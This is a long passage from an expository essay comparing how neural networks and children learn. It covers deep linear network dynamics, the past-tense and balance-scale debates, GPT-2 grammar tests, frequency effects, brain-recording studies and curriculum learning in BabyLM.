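Let a be how much of a distinction the network has learned. It rises from a small starting value a₀ towards the full strength s, along this curve:

a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

Here t is training time and τ is a constant, which is larger when the learning rate is smaller. The curve comes from a simpler equation for how fast a changes:

da/dt = (2/τ) × a × (s − a)

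Learning slows as s − a, the amount left to learn, shrinks. It is also slow when a is small, because a distinction has to pass through both layers. Strengthening one layer has little effect on the output while the other passes on almost nothing, so gradient descent barely changes either. As both grow, each speeds up the other's growth.

Setting a to s/2 and solving for t gives the time at which the network has learned half of a distinction:

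t = (τ/2s) × ln(s/a₀ − 1)

With τ = 1 and a₀ = 0.001, the network has half learned a distinction of strength 4 at t = ln(3999)/8 ≈ 1.04, and one of strength 1 at t = ln(999)/2 ≈ 3.45. The stronger distinction goes from 10% to 90% learned in about 0.55 time units, and the weaker one takes about 2.2. Smaller starting weights make the rise look more abrupt because they lengthen the wait before it. With a₀ = 0.000001, the network has half learned the weaker distinction only at t ≈ 6.91, but the rise from 10% to 90% still takes about 2.2.

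In a network with one layer of weights, learning doesn't depend on the progress of a second layer. The network learns each distinction at a rate of (s − b)/τ, where s is the strength of the distinction, b is how much of it the network has learned, and τ is a time constant. It learns a strong distinction faster but has proportionally more to learn, so it reaches the halfway point of every distinction at the same time, about t = 0.69τ.

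| Time | Two layers, strength 4 | Two layers, strength 1 | One layer, either strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.3% | 39% |
| 1 | 43% | 0.7% | 63% |
| 2 | over 99% | 5% | 86% |
| 3 | over 99% | 29% | 95% |
| 4 | over 99% | 75% | 98% |
| 5 | over 99% | 96% | 99% |

Both networks end up with the same predictions for every item, and each network's learning rule stays fixed throughout training. The sudden improvement in the two-layer network therefore does not indicate that a new learning process has begun.

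The two-layer network also makes a mistake like those of children, who sometimes believe things they cannot have learned from experience, such as that worms have bones. In the network, the prediction that a salmon flies first rises and then falls. Learning what the four items have in common raises it to 0.25, since one item in four flies, and learning to tell animals from plants raises it to 0.5, since one of the two animals flies. It drops to 0 only when the network learns to tell the canary from the salmon. In the one-layer network, the same three contributions (0.25, 0.25 and −0.5) grow in proportion and cancel out, so the mistake never appears.

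### The data as a common cause

The two-layer network's learning order results from the data and the network's depth. A child lives among the same animals and plants, so the broad distinction between them also explains more of what she sees than finer distinctions do, however she learns. If she learns by building theories, as Gopnik and Wellman propose, she might settle on the broad distinction first because it has the most evidence behind it. She and the network would then learn in the same order through different mechanisms.

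The one-layer network had the same data but did not show this order, so a learner that does show it probably doesn't work like the one-layer network. Many other mechanisms remain possible.

People tend to learn the name "bird" more quickly than "animal" or "robin", so they do not always learn broad categories first. Saxe and colleagues can also produce this advantage for the middle level, using data in which categories at that level are especially unlike each other. This supports the view that the data determine the order of learning. It also makes the theory harder to test on children, because the theory could fit several different orders unless someone measures what the children have experienced.

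In *Stage-like Emergence of Task Strategies in Animals and in Neural Networks*, Boyd-Meredith, Holobetz and Saxe (2025) trained mice to run down a virtual corridor and lick a spout for water in one of two zones. A pattern on the wall indicated which zone would give the reward. The mice first licked everywhere, then in both zones, then in the far zone only if they had not already had their reward, and finally in the zone the pattern indicated. A small network trained by gradient descent went through the same four strategies without testing any hypotheses, so the sequence alone does not show that the mice were testing one hypothesis after another.

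The researchers had to adjust the network to match the mice. Its strategies depended on which inputs they gave it, and to get the third strategy, they added a memory of whether it had already received a reward on that run. The experiment shows that a learner can go through these stages without testing hypotheses, but the mice may still have been testing them.

### What forms in the hidden layer

The theory also offers something to people who think that learning of this kind produces an internal model. Saxe and colleagues give a formula for the activity of the hidden layer. For each distinction, item i has the position

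hᵢ = √a(t) × vᵢ

where vᵢ says which side of the distinction the item falls on, and how far. At first the four items produce almost the same activity. Then the animals move away from the plants, and later the canary moves away from the salmon and the oak from the rose. With the strengths in our table, the canary ends up at a distance of 1.41 from the salmon and 1.65 from the oak. The hidden layer has come to mirror the hierarchy in the data, although nobody labelled anything as an animal or a plant.

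The network also uses this arrangement, because every prediction passes through the hidden layer. We can see the effect by teaching it a new fact, for example that canaries are warm-blooded, while changing only the weights that lead from the hidden layer to the new property. The paper's formula for how far the network extends the fact to another item j is

prediction for j = (hⱼ · hᵢ) / |hᵢ|²

where i is the canary and the dot multiplies the two sets of positions and adds up the results. Suppose we teach the fact when the network can tell animals from plants but not yet a canary from a salmon. It then predicts 1.00 for the salmon and 0.21 for the oak. At the end of training, the figures are 0.37 and 0.14. Children's guesses about new facts also tend to become more specific as they grow up.

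The one-layer network would not extend the fact about the canary to the salmon, because learning it changes only a weight that belongs to the canary. So two networks can give the same answers to every question from their training and different answers to a new one. The two-layer network has a very small internal model of which living things resemble which. We know this from the equations, much as we can tell from its pulleys that Kelvin's tide predictor has a model of the tides.

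### When the starting weights are different

The formulas assume that the weights start out small and roughly balanced between the two layers. Without that assumption, even a two-layer network can have the right answers and a hidden layer that doesn't mirror the hierarchy. Let W₁ and W₂ be the two layers of weights. We can multiply W₁ by any invertible matrix Q and undo the change in the next layer:

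(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁) = W₂W₁

The distances between items in a network's hidden layer can change so much that the canary lies closer to the rose than to the salmon, even though all the network's predictions stay the same. When Saxe and colleagues trained pairs of networks from small random weights, the two networks in each pair arranged the items in nearly the same way. Pairs that started from large random weights learned the same predictions but arranged the items differently.

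Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, worked out what happens between these extremes. They varied λ (lambda), which measures how much larger the second layer's weights are than the first's. When λ is zero, the network is in what researchers call the rich regime: it learns one distinction after another, and its hidden layer mirrors the hierarchy. When λ is far from zero in either direction, the network learns all the distinctions together, as a one-layer network does. In this lazy regime, the layer that started with large weights takes on hardly any of the task's structure.

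The layer with small weights can still take on that structure. Dominé and colleagues taught their networks a new property for one item, as in the canary example. Networks with a large positive λ extended the property to other items according to the hierarchy, even though they had not learned in stages, while those with a large negative λ did not. The absence of stages is therefore not good evidence that a network lacks useful internal structure.

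Someone defending the analogy might reply that brains are limited in which arrangements they can use, because neurons are noisy. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2026) offers some support for this. It reports that two networks can do the same thing with different representations, and different things with similar ones, but that networks whose performance withstands noise in the weights must use representations specific to the task. Among the networks that Dominé and colleagues studied, those with λ at zero withstood such noise best. Brains and some AI systems might therefore arrive at similar representations because both have to tolerate noise, much as octopuses and vertebrates independently evolved similar eyes.

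### Nonlinear and deeper networks

The networks people use are nonlinear and usually have many layers. An earlier simulation by Rogers and McClelland gives some reason to think that the pattern extends to them. Its nonlinear network also separated animals from plants first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual items.

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) offers a more general explanation. Learning stalls near saddle points, which are settings of the weights where the gradient is zero although some nearby settings give lower error. At these points the network computes only what a smaller network of the same design could. When it moves away from a saddle point, it starts using one or a few more units. A unit can be a hidden neuron, a filter in an image network, or an attention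 head (a part of a language model that draws information from other words). The network's solutions become more complex in that they need more units, but a teacher might not consider the later ones harder.

The paper shows that such points exist in deep networks of many designs, but it analyses the course of learning only for two-layer networks. It also identifies cases in which the stages generally disappear. Large random starting weights usually prevent them, and tanh, a common choice for the simple function applied to each sum, probably does too. If all the distinctions in the data are equally strong, a linear network learns them all at once after the initial wait.

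In a simplified attention network, the stages have a different cause. The unit that happens to start with the largest weights grows first, and the others follow. When Zhang and colleagues made all the strengths in the data equal, the plateaus became shorter but did not disappear. Adding attention heads also shortened them. So a network can learn in stages because of chance differences in its starting weights, even when the data contain no broad and fine distinctions.

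Mathematicians understand the linear case well. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) proves that learning alternates between long waits and quick jumps, and that the waits lengthen as the starting weights shrink. Developers usually compute the gradient on small random batches of data, which makes training noisy. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that this noise does not fundamentally alter the pattern.

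Results for nonlinear networks are less complete. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) reports that the same staging appears "less exactly" in nonlinear and attention-based models. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), proving that this staging lasts throughout training is still an open problem, especially for deeper networks. Plateaus may also have causes other than depth, since *Scaling of learning time for high dimensional inputs* (2026) traces saddle points to the way individual nonlinear neurons learn.

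Saxe and colleagues say their model can capture only a small part of how people handle meaning. They list theory of mind and causal reasoning among the abilities that need nonlinear processing, so we cannot use the formula for half-learning times to predict when a network will acquire them.

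## Comparisons of learning order in children and in networks

The equations for simple networks do not extend to grammar or vocabulary. To study the order of learning in these areas, researchers train a network, test it at intervals, and compare the results with what psychologists have observed in children. This work began in the 1980s, and two early disputes about it raised problems that also affect the newer studies of language models.

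### "Goed" and the past-tense network

Many English-speaking children first say "went", then sometimes say "goed", and later return to "went". Adults don't say "goed", so psychologists took the error as a sign that children had discovered a rule for the past tense and were applying it too widely.

Rumelhart and McClelland (1986), in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, reproduced the order in which children learn the past tense, using a network with no built-in rule for adding "-ed". A single layer of weights connected a code for the sound of a verb to a code for the sound of its past tense. The network first got common irregular verbs right, then began adding "-ed" to them, and then slowly returned to the correct forms.

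Pinker and Prince (1988), in *On Language and Connectionism*, traced the network's overregularization errors to its training schedule. Rumelhart and McClelland first trained it on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular. After ten passes, they added 410 more, most of them regular. The share of irregular verbs fell abruptly from 80% to 20%, and the errors began. The schedule had a rationale, since children's first verbs tend to be common ones, and many common verbs are irregular. But Pinker and Prince found no comparable jump in children's vocabularies around the age when "goed" appears. They also pointed to mistakes by the network that no child would make, such as "membled" as the past tense of "mail".

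In *From Rote Learning to System Building*, Plunkett and Marchman (1993) trained a later network by adding verbs gradually, and it still regularised some irregular ones. A network therefore does not need a sudden change of input to make such errors. Children make these errors less often than the textbook story suggests. In *Overregularization in Language Acquisition*, Marcus, Pinker and colleagues (1992) put the median rate at about 2.5% of the irregular past tenses that children produce. These findings do not settle whether children use a rule.

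The debate over rules and associations has since extended to language models. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* describes a study by Hofmann and colleagues in which a model turned invented adjectives into nouns, such as "friquish" into "friquishness". Resemblance to familiar words such as "selfish" explained this choice better than a rule did. According to the review, people also generalise mainly by analogy, but they draw on a mental dictionary with one entry for "cat" and "cats", whereas the model seems to draw on every instance of every word in its training data. If so, people and the model can give the same answer while drawing on different stores of knowledge.

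### The balance scale

The psychologist Robert Siegler showed children a beam with weights on pegs at various distances from the middle, and asked them which side would go down. Their answers fitted four rules, which children tend to adopt in this order:

1. The side with more weight goes down.
2. The side with more weight goes down, but if the weights are equal, the side with the greater distance does.
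3. Both weight and distance matter, but the child muddles through when they point to different sides.
4. The side with the larger product of weight and distance goes down.

Suppose there are three weights on the second peg to the left and two weights on the fourth peg to the right. A child who uses rule 1 says left. The correct answer is right, because 2 × 4 is more than 3 × 2.

McClelland (1989), in *Parallel Distributed Processing: Implications for Cognition and Development*, trained a small network on balance-scale problems. Its answers fitted rule 1, then rule 2, then rule 3, and sometimes rule 4. Two design choices contributed to this order. McClelland gave the network separate hidden units for weight and distance, and he made problems with equal distances several times more common, assuming that children have more experience of differences in weight. The network learned about weight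 first because weight usually decided the answer. As with the past tense, the order came largely from the training data, though the assumption behind the data was easier to defend in this case.

In *On the Validity of Simulating Stagewise Development by Means of PDP Networks*, Raijmakers, van Koten and Molenaar (1996) tested whether the network's changes were stage transitions in a strict sense. They used catastrophe theory, the mathematics of systems that jump while the conditions around them change smoothly. One sign of such a jump is hysteresis, in which the system switches at different points depending on the direction of change. For example, a tester might keep the weights equal and move one of them outwards, peg by peg, and then back again. A child who shows hysteresis might start to take distance into account when the weight reaches the fourth peg, and stop only when it has come back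 to the second.

Raijmakers and colleagues replicated McClelland's simulations and found no evidence of such transitions. Jansen and van der Maas (2001) later reported several of the signs in children moving from rule 1 to rule 2. So the network went through the rules in the right order but apparently did not move between them as children do. A steep but smooth rise, like that of the two-layer linear network, does not count as a jump by this standard.

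### Three kinds of sentence

Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023), in *Language acquisition*, tested 48 copies of GPT-2, an early language model, on grammar during training. They trained the copies on the same collection of Wikipedia articles, each from different random starting weights, and ran 96 tests after every 100 training steps. Each test consisted of pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and the model got a pair right if it gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

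By the end of training, all 48 models performed above chance on 64 of the tests. They tended to learn the skills tested in a similar order, with an average correlation of 0.74 between pairs of models. Scores on nearly all of these tests began to improve within the first 300 steps, but at different speeds. The models started learning hard skills before they had finished learning easy ones, so the order was consistent but had no distinct stages.

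The data on children came from Friedmann and colleagues, who had recorded the spontaneous speech of 54 Hebrew-speaking children aged 18 to 71 months. They counted a structure as learned if it appeared in the child's sample, which averaged about 150 utterances. Only three structures had a good counterpart among the models' tests: simple sentences ("The boy sang"), questions ("What sound does a cow make?") and relative clauses ("The boy that I saw sang"). Children learn them in that order, and 46 of the 48 models did too.

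Evanson and colleagues put the probability of the models all matching children's learning order by chance at about 10⁻³⁶, treating the models as independent. But the models had the same design and were trained on the same text, so their agreement mostly shows that this design learns this text in a consistent order. Three structures can be learned in six orders, so if every model followed a single order unrelated to children's, that order would still have a one in six chance of matching.

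The tests are also narrower than they sound, because all three checked only whether the model prefers the right form of the verb, singular or plural. A model that matches the verb to the nearest noun will get "The cat of the lady is hungry" right but "The cat of the ladies is hungry" wrong. On sentences where this shortcut fails, the models barely reached chance level for questions and did not get above it for relative clauses. So what they learned last was mostly the shortcut. A larger GPT-2, trained on more than 200 times as much text, was right on over 75% of the sentences where the shortcut fails.

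The result also depends on how learning is defined. For the comparison with children, the researchers counted a structure as learned once a model's accuracy passed 55%. When they instead measured how long a model took to reach 90% of its own final accuracy, agreement in simple sentences was among the last things learned, and one test of long-distance questions was among the first. They suspect noise caused this, since a model with low final accuracy on a test can reach 90% of that level early by chance. They also say they cannot tell whether the models learned simple sentences first because those sentences are simple or because they are common.

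### Common words and short sequences

Word frequency explains much of the order in which single words are learned. In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, Chang and Bergen (2022) trained several kinds of network and tracked how well each predicted over 600 words during training. The words came from a checklist on which parents mark what their child understands or says. Both children and networks were slower to learn words that occur in longer utterances. But the networks relied far more on frequency than children do, and the effects of a word's length, part of speech and concreteness differed markedly between the two. Children have a head start on words for things they can see and touch, but concreteness gave no such help to the networks, which had only text.

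The loss function explains why frequency affects a network's learning so much. A network that starts by giving every token in a 50,000-token vocabulary the same probability has a loss of ln(50,000) ≈ 10.8 on each token. If about one token in twenty is "the", the network can learn to give "the" a probability of 0.05 in every context, which reduces its loss on each occurrence of "the" to −ln(0.05) ≈ 3.0. For a word that makes up one token in a million, the same sort of learning can lower the loss 50,000 times less often.

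Chang and Bergen found that the networks' predictions first followed the frequencies of single words, then loosely followed the probabilities of two-word sequences, and only later became more sophisticated. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, measured how much of models' predictions such simple statistics can explain. They used 1,418 model copies, nearly all of them checkpoints. The models had between 14 million and 12 billion weights and three quite different designs, and each had learned from one of two large text collections.

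The researchers tried to predict the probability that each model gave to a word in a sentence it had not seen. They used three things:

- the word's frequency
- its 5-gram probability, which reflects how often the word follows the preceding four words in the training text (as "the" follows "at the end of")
- how close it is in meaning to the words before it

When the influence of frequency peaked early in training, these three measures explained between 86% and 98% of the variation in a model's predictions, depending on the model. Then the influence of frequency fell and that of the five-word sequences rose, until both levelled off. The three measures came to explain less of the variation, but always at least half after the first steps of training. When models of different designs were trained on the same text in the same order, their predictions correlated at 0.93 or more from step 80 onwards.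 Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the task of predicting the next word may itself be the decisive cause of the phases.

Their study provides a baseline for comparisons with children, though it did not involve any. If frequency and short sequences account for most of what a model does early in training, a child-like order at that point is to be expected, whether or not the model has an internal model of anything. The study does not show that language models lack internal models. A system that understood every sentence perfectly would still give common words a higher probability, because they are more common. The simple measures also explained the least in the largest models, which had begun to outperform the others on standard benchmarks late in training. Whatever these models learned beyond frequency is probably in the part of their behavior that the measures left unexplained.

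### "The" before "a"

Children and a language model seem to shift their use of the articles "the" and "a" in opposite directions as they learn. *Large Language Models and Children Have Different Learning Trajectories in Determiner Acquisition*, by La Fiandra, Fernandez Echeverri and colleagues, compares annotated speech from four children, starting at the age of 18 months, with the output of a small language model, Pythia-70m, at 15 training checkpoints. The children at first often left the article out ("It has book inside it"), and when they used one, it was more often "a". The model never left an article out, and at the earliest checkpoint the only article it produced was "the". Both the children and the model ended up using the two articles about equally.

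The researchers offer a plausible explanation. "The" is about twice as common as "a" and "an" in a large sample of American English, so a system that learns from frequency should produce it first. A child who says "the ball" needs some idea that the listener can tell which ball she means. In an experiment they cite, 19-month-olds expected an adult who asked for "the ball" to get the one ball the adult could see, while 14-month-olds accepted either of two balls.

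However, the model didn't use "the" normally. Given the line "okay here you go", it continued with "and the, and the the the" and kept going until it reached its length limit. The researchers had also set it to choose the most probable word at every step, so if "the" had a probability of 4% and "a" a probability of 3%, it would have produced "the" every time. La Fiandra and colleagues acknowledge that this setting may have exaggerated the preference for "the".

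The evidence from children is also uncertain. In some laboratory experiments children overuse "the", and the parents in this study used the two articles about equally, so the children may not have been departing from the frequencies they heard at home. La Fiandra and colleagues conclude that the two orders reflect different goals and learning processes. They may well be right, but a difference in order is hardly better evidence about mechanism than a similarity is, since the same network might have produced "a" first if it had been trained on different text.

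### Finished models and models in training

Language models might learn more like children if they were trained on the kind of speech children hear. *Acquisition in Babies and Machines* (Rossi, Formichi and colleagues, 2025) compared NeTS-3M, a model trained only on Italian speech addressed to children, with three other Italian models trained on larger and more varied texts. NeTS-3M's training text was 3 million tokens long, roughly as much as a four-year-old has heard.

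Rossi and colleagues first had to decide what order children follow, because linguists disagree about it. According to the Growing Trees theory, a child's sentences gain structure from the bottom up, so simple statements come first, then basic questions, then relative clauses and "why" questions. In the rival Neo-Emergentist approach, basic questions appear in the first stage along with simple statements. The researchers wrote 8,900 sentences of 17 types and measured each model's perplexity, which is higher for sentences to which the model assigns a lower probability. The table gives the average perplexity at each Growing Trees stage for NeTS-3M and for the largest model, Minerva, which has 7 billion weights.

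| Model | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeTS-3M | 33.8 | 61.6 | 65.1 |
| Minerva | 32.3 | 41.4 | 48.5 |

Perplexity rose from stage to stage in all four models. When the researchers controlled for sentence length, the Growing Trees stages helped predict perplexity in every model, but the Neo-Emergentist stages did not help in any. Some sentence types within the stages were exceptions. "Why" questions, which children learn late, were among the easiest sentences for all the models (perplexity around 30), while transitive sentences, which children learn early, were harder than expected (around 52).

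For three of the four models, these figures don't show the order of learning, because the researchers tested the models only after training. Even adults find some relative clauses harder to read than "Luigi is going up", years after learning both. Rossi and colleagues also tested NeTS-3M during training. The gap between stages 1 and 2 remained the largest, and the gap between stages 2 and 3 shrank but did not close. This is some evidence of a child-like order, but a pattern that parents use often would also be easier for the model than one they rarely use. The team averaged over 100 versions of each sentence pattern to cancel out the effect of particular words, but this doesn't control for how common the pattern is.

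*From Babbling to Fluency* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reaches a less favourable conclusion. It proposes three stages, from understanding words through complex grammar to logical reasoning, and uses them to compare older and newer language models. Newer models did better overall, but their progress did not strictly follow the human path. They came closest to people on features that are easy to pick up from the training text, such as average word length. Companies change the design, size and training data between releases, so this departure from the human path doesn't tell us much about how any single model learns. The study in which raters placed 29 models on a scale of human developmental stages has the same weakness.

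Part of *DevBench* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2024), a set of seven language tasks for models that handle both pictures and text, avoids this problem. Children and adults have done the same tasks, and the study compares patterns of answers instead of scores, so it matters which wrong picture a learner chooses. During training, the answers of one model, OpenCLIP, grew more like those of adults. Some of this must be due to the model getting more answers right, since adults are mostly right, and the study also found that models with higher scores resembled people more closely. A developmental parallel would require early checkpoints to make the mistakes of young children in particular.

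### Recordings from 46 brains

*Emergence of Language in the Developing Brain* (Evanson, Bulteau and colleagues, 2025) compared networks with children's brains. Two of its researchers had also trained the 48 GPT-2 models. The study, led from Meta AI and the Rothschild Foundation Hospital in Paris, included 46 French-speaking patients aged 2 to 46. Doctors at the hospital had implanted a total of 7,427 electrodes in the patients' brains to monitor severe epilepsy. The patients listened to an audiobook of *The Little Prince* for 40 minutes on average. The researchers divided them into three groups, aged 2 to 5, 6 to 11, and 12 or over.

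In the first analysis, which did not use AI models, the team looked for traces of speech sounds (whether a consonant is nasal, for example) and of simple facts about words, such as how common a word is and whether it is a noun or a verb. Traces of the sounds did not differ significantly between the age groups. Traces of the facts about words were weaker in the youngest children than in the two older groups. The team also could not detect language features in several areas of the youngest children's brains where the older patients showed them.

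The team then compared the recordings with two networks, wav2vec 2.0 and the language model Llama 3.1, using an untrained copy of each with random weights and a fully trained copy. The trained wav2vec 2.0 had learned from 53,000 hours of speech, and the trained Llama 3.1 from 15.6 trillion tokens of text. Even the untrained copies predicted some of the brain activity, and training improved the predictions in every age group. With Llama 3.1, training helped more in each of the older groups than in the youngest (p = 0.02 and p = 0.04, one-tailed tests). Age had no clear effect on the corresponding measure for wav2vec 2.0.

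According to the paper's abstract, the models learned representations that "can only be identified in the adult human brain". This overstates the results. Training brought some benefit even for the youngest group, and children aged 6 to 11 did not differ significantly from the group aged 12 and over. "From about the age of six" would be more accurate than "adult".

To measure such a match, the researchers feed the network the words or sounds that the patient heard, record its internal activity, and reduce that activity to 50 numbers at each moment. They then find the weighted sum of those numbers that best predicts the signal at one electrode, and test it on a part of the recording that they had set aside. A score of 1 would be perfect and 0 is chance, but scores are low because brain recordings are noisy. In the first analysis, the main speech area scored about 0.05 in the youngest group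 and 0.13 in the middle one.

The prediction succeeds whenever something in the network varies along with something in the brain. Suppose an electrode picks up a stronger response to rare words, and the network's activity also differs between rare and common words. Some weighted sum of that activity will then predict the electrode's signal, even if the network and the brain have nothing else in common. An untrained network can do fairly well for the same reason. Its weights are random, but it reacts in a similar way each time it gets the same word, so its activity still contains information about which words came when.

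A match between a network and the brain shows that they contain some of the same information, but not that they compute it in the same way or that either uses it. Kauf, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) found in *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure* that in adults, the meanings of individual words contribute most of the match, and sentence structure much less.

The effect of age could also come from differences in comprehension. If a three-year-old follows less of *The Little Prince* than a ten-year-old does, her brain will contain fewer traces of the story's vocabulary, and a network that has learned that vocabulary will predict her brain less well. The effect would then reflect the already known fact that children come to understand more, and would not be evidence about the path the network took. Evanson and colleagues acknowledge that the patients' severe epilepsy may have affected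 how their brains handle language. They also note that no patient was under two, so the study misses the period in which children learn their first words.

### How the 2025 review reads these results

*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* overstates what the brain study found. It says that the maturation of the child's brain "appears to be spontaneously recapitulated by LLMs during their training", and that an analysis of checkpoints shows a progression from child-like features to adult ones. Evanson and colleagues compared only the beginning and the end of training, so their results don't show how the network changed in between.

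Another study cited in the review, by Nakagi and colleagues (2025), did look at what happens in between. It reported that a model's match with brain activity first rises, then falls, and later returns. The recordings from the 46 patients provide no evidence that children's brains do the same.

Other parallels in the review are also looser than they appear. It says Chang and Bergen found a "babbling phase" followed by the acquisition of syntax and then of semantics. In their own summary, Chang and Bergen describe a progression from word frequencies to two-word sequences to more nuanced predictions. The review also says that models, like children, have critical periods after which they learn less easily. For this it cites a 1997 paper on language development in humans, which provides no evidence about language models.

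The review attributes the parallels to the structure of language itself, which it says guides all learners along a similar path. This is a reasonable hypothesis, and it fits the order in which GPT-2 learned its three kinds of sentence. Frequency could also explain that order, since sentences with more structure are generally rarer. As with the word "justice", researchers could separate the two explanations by changing the frequencies, for example by training a model on text in which relative clauses are as common as simple sentences.

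For now, frequency is the better-supported explanation for the models' learning order, because Michaelov and colleagues measured its effect across more than a thousand checkpoints. It works less well for children, who learn many concrete words earlier than frequency alone would predict. If both findings hold, models and children reach some of the same milestones in the same order for partly different reasons. Even if the review's hypothesis is correct, the structure of language would explain the shared order, and we would still need other evidence for an internal model.

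### Asking a finished model to play a child

The review's other main parallel comes from Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2024), who instructed GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to play a total of 1,296 children aged one to six. The older simulated children used more complex language and did better on false belief tasks, which test whether someone can predict what a person with a mistaken belief will do.

But the model learned nothing between one simulated child and the next. Its weights were the same throughout, and the researchers could have simulated the six-year-old before the one-year-old. The rising curve shows that the model has learned how people of different ages talk, possibly from transcripts, novels and advice for parents. A novelist can write convincing dialogue for a toddler, but nobody would use it to work out how she learned to speak. Milička and colleagues describe the result fairly in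 their paper's title, writing that language models can "downplay their cognitive abilities" to suit the character they are playing.

To learn how a model changes during training, researchers would have to give the same test to a series of checkpoints without asking any of them to imitate a child. Imitating a two-year-old is an advanced skill, and an early checkpoint would be bad at it. When Pythia-70m was still answering everything with strings of "and" and "the", it would presumably have given the same reply whatever age the researchers asked for.

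## Experiments that change the order, timing or source of training data

GPT-2 and Hebrew-speaking children learned three kinds of sentence in the same order. Changing what they learn from could tell us whether they did so for the same reason, which watching more of them learn would not. If the reason is the same, the same change should have the same effect on both.

Suppose a tourist office teaches some new guides the main streets before the alleys, and others the alleys first. The first group learns faster, because those guides can attach each alley to a map they already have in their heads. A program that builds a map should also learn faster with the main streets first, while one that stores a separate route for every pair of sights should do about as well with either order. Changing the order of training could therefore distinguish the two programs even if they give identical directions.

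A matching effect wouldn't prove that the program has a map. Perhaps the guides who started with the alleys got discouraged, and the program did badly with alleys for an unrelated reason. A mismatch is usually more informative, because it suggests that order matters for different reasons in the two learners, or affects only one of them. Shah and colleagues call for manipulations like this in the last stage of their procedure.

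### Easy lessons first

Elman (1993), in *Learning and Development in Neural Networks*, trained a small network to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial grammar. Some sentences contained relative clauses, so the network sometimes had to match a verb to a noun several words back. It failed when it got the full mix of sentences from the start, but succeeded when Elman began with simple sentences and gradually added complex ones. It also succeeded on the full mix if he limited its memory at first and then extended it. This second method was appealing as an account of childhood learning because children's memory also grows, and a short memory would simplify the input without a teacher's help.

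*Language Acquisition in the Absence of Explicit Negative Evidence* (Rohde and Plaut, 1999) failed to reproduce the benefit of starting small. Its networks learned similar artificial languages from the full mix of training data, and starting small did more harm as the languages became more like English. *Curriculum Learning* (Bengio and colleagues, 2009) revived the idea, and papers on current language models, such as *What Makes a Good Curriculum?* (2025), trace easy-to-hard training back to both Elman and Bengio.

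The BabyLM Challenge has since drawn many attempts to design a curriculum for real text. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), it started in 2023 and usually has one track for models trained on up to 100 million words and another for up to 10 million. The first round's report, *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), explains that these amounts are similar to what human learners receive and several orders of magnitude smaller than what ordinary language models get. Participants can train on the words in any order.

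*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports on 32 models. The organisers allowed at most ten passes through the permitted amount of text, because they considered dozens or hundreds of repetitions implausible for a child. Curriculum learning was the most popular approach, as in earlier rounds, but the best results came from changes to the network's design or training objective.

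The table shows some results from the 10-million-word track. The language score covers tasks such as telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The human-likeness score compares models with people on measures such as how long people take to read a word and which endings they give to invented words. Higher is better for both scores.

| Model | Main idea | Human-likeness | Language tasks |
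|---|---|---|---|
| MoEP | Several specialised sub-networks | 31.5 | 53.2 |
| AMLM-Hard | Practises on words it finds hard to predict | 26.7 | 58.0 |
| AMLM-Hard-Decay | A variant of the same method | 8.4 | 58.3 |
| GPT-BERT (baseline) | Two ways of predicting words, mixed equally | 13.4 | 57.3 |
| GPT-2 (baseline) | Plain next-word prediction | 19.8 | 49.1 |

AMLM-Hard-Decay, which scored best on language tasks, focuses training on hard words, which is nearly the opposite of starting small. MoEP, which scored best on human-likeness, uses an engineering technique with no obvious connection to childhood. The two versions of AMLM-Hard score almost the same on language but 26.7 and 8.4 on human-likeness, so I would not put much weight on a model's human-likeness score.

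In the 100-million-word track, the best listed entry scored 58.4 on language tasks, below the 63.0 scored by the best version of GPT-BERT, the previous year's winner. GPT-BERT's training schedule slightly resembles Elman's growing memory. It trains on sequences of 128 tokens for the first 60% of its steps, then 256, then 512. The organisers do not report a version without this schedule, so we can't tell how much it contributes.

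Entries in a competition differ in many ways at once, so a competition is not a controlled experiment. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) compares curricula with random order more directly, training language models with six measures of difficulty and five ways of ordering the data. Some combinations of measure and schedule did consistently better than random order, particularly in the early and middle phases of training, and a curriculum also worked as a warm-up. An advantage found mainly in those phases suggests that the models learned faster, but they may not have ended up any different. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) calls the evidence on such curricula mixed. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) announces the fourth BabyLM round, which keeps the limit of 100 million words and adds a multilingual track.

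If networks do about as well with shuffled lessons, the order of the lessons is probably not what gives them an internal model, if they have one. That would weaken the curriculum version of the developmental argument. A defender could reply that two networks with similar scores might still differ inside, with only the one that had a good curriculum holding a proper model. That is possible, but testing it would require examining the networks' internals.

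### A second language, early or late

People who start a second language after childhood usually end up less proficient than those who grew up with it. They also rarely forget their first language, even if they stop hearing it, whereas young children can. Some Korean-born adoptees in France did not recognise Korean at all, although they had lived in Korea for up to eight years.

Many psychologists explain these facts by a critical period, after which the brain becomes less plastic, meaning less ready to change. They disagree about whether the brain loses plasticity on a biological schedule (the innate view) or because of learning itself (the experiential view). Early work on small networks supported the experiential view, because units that had settled into extreme values barely changed afterwards, even when their predictions were badly wrong. If learning reduces plasticity in every successful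 statistical learner, it should do so in language models too.

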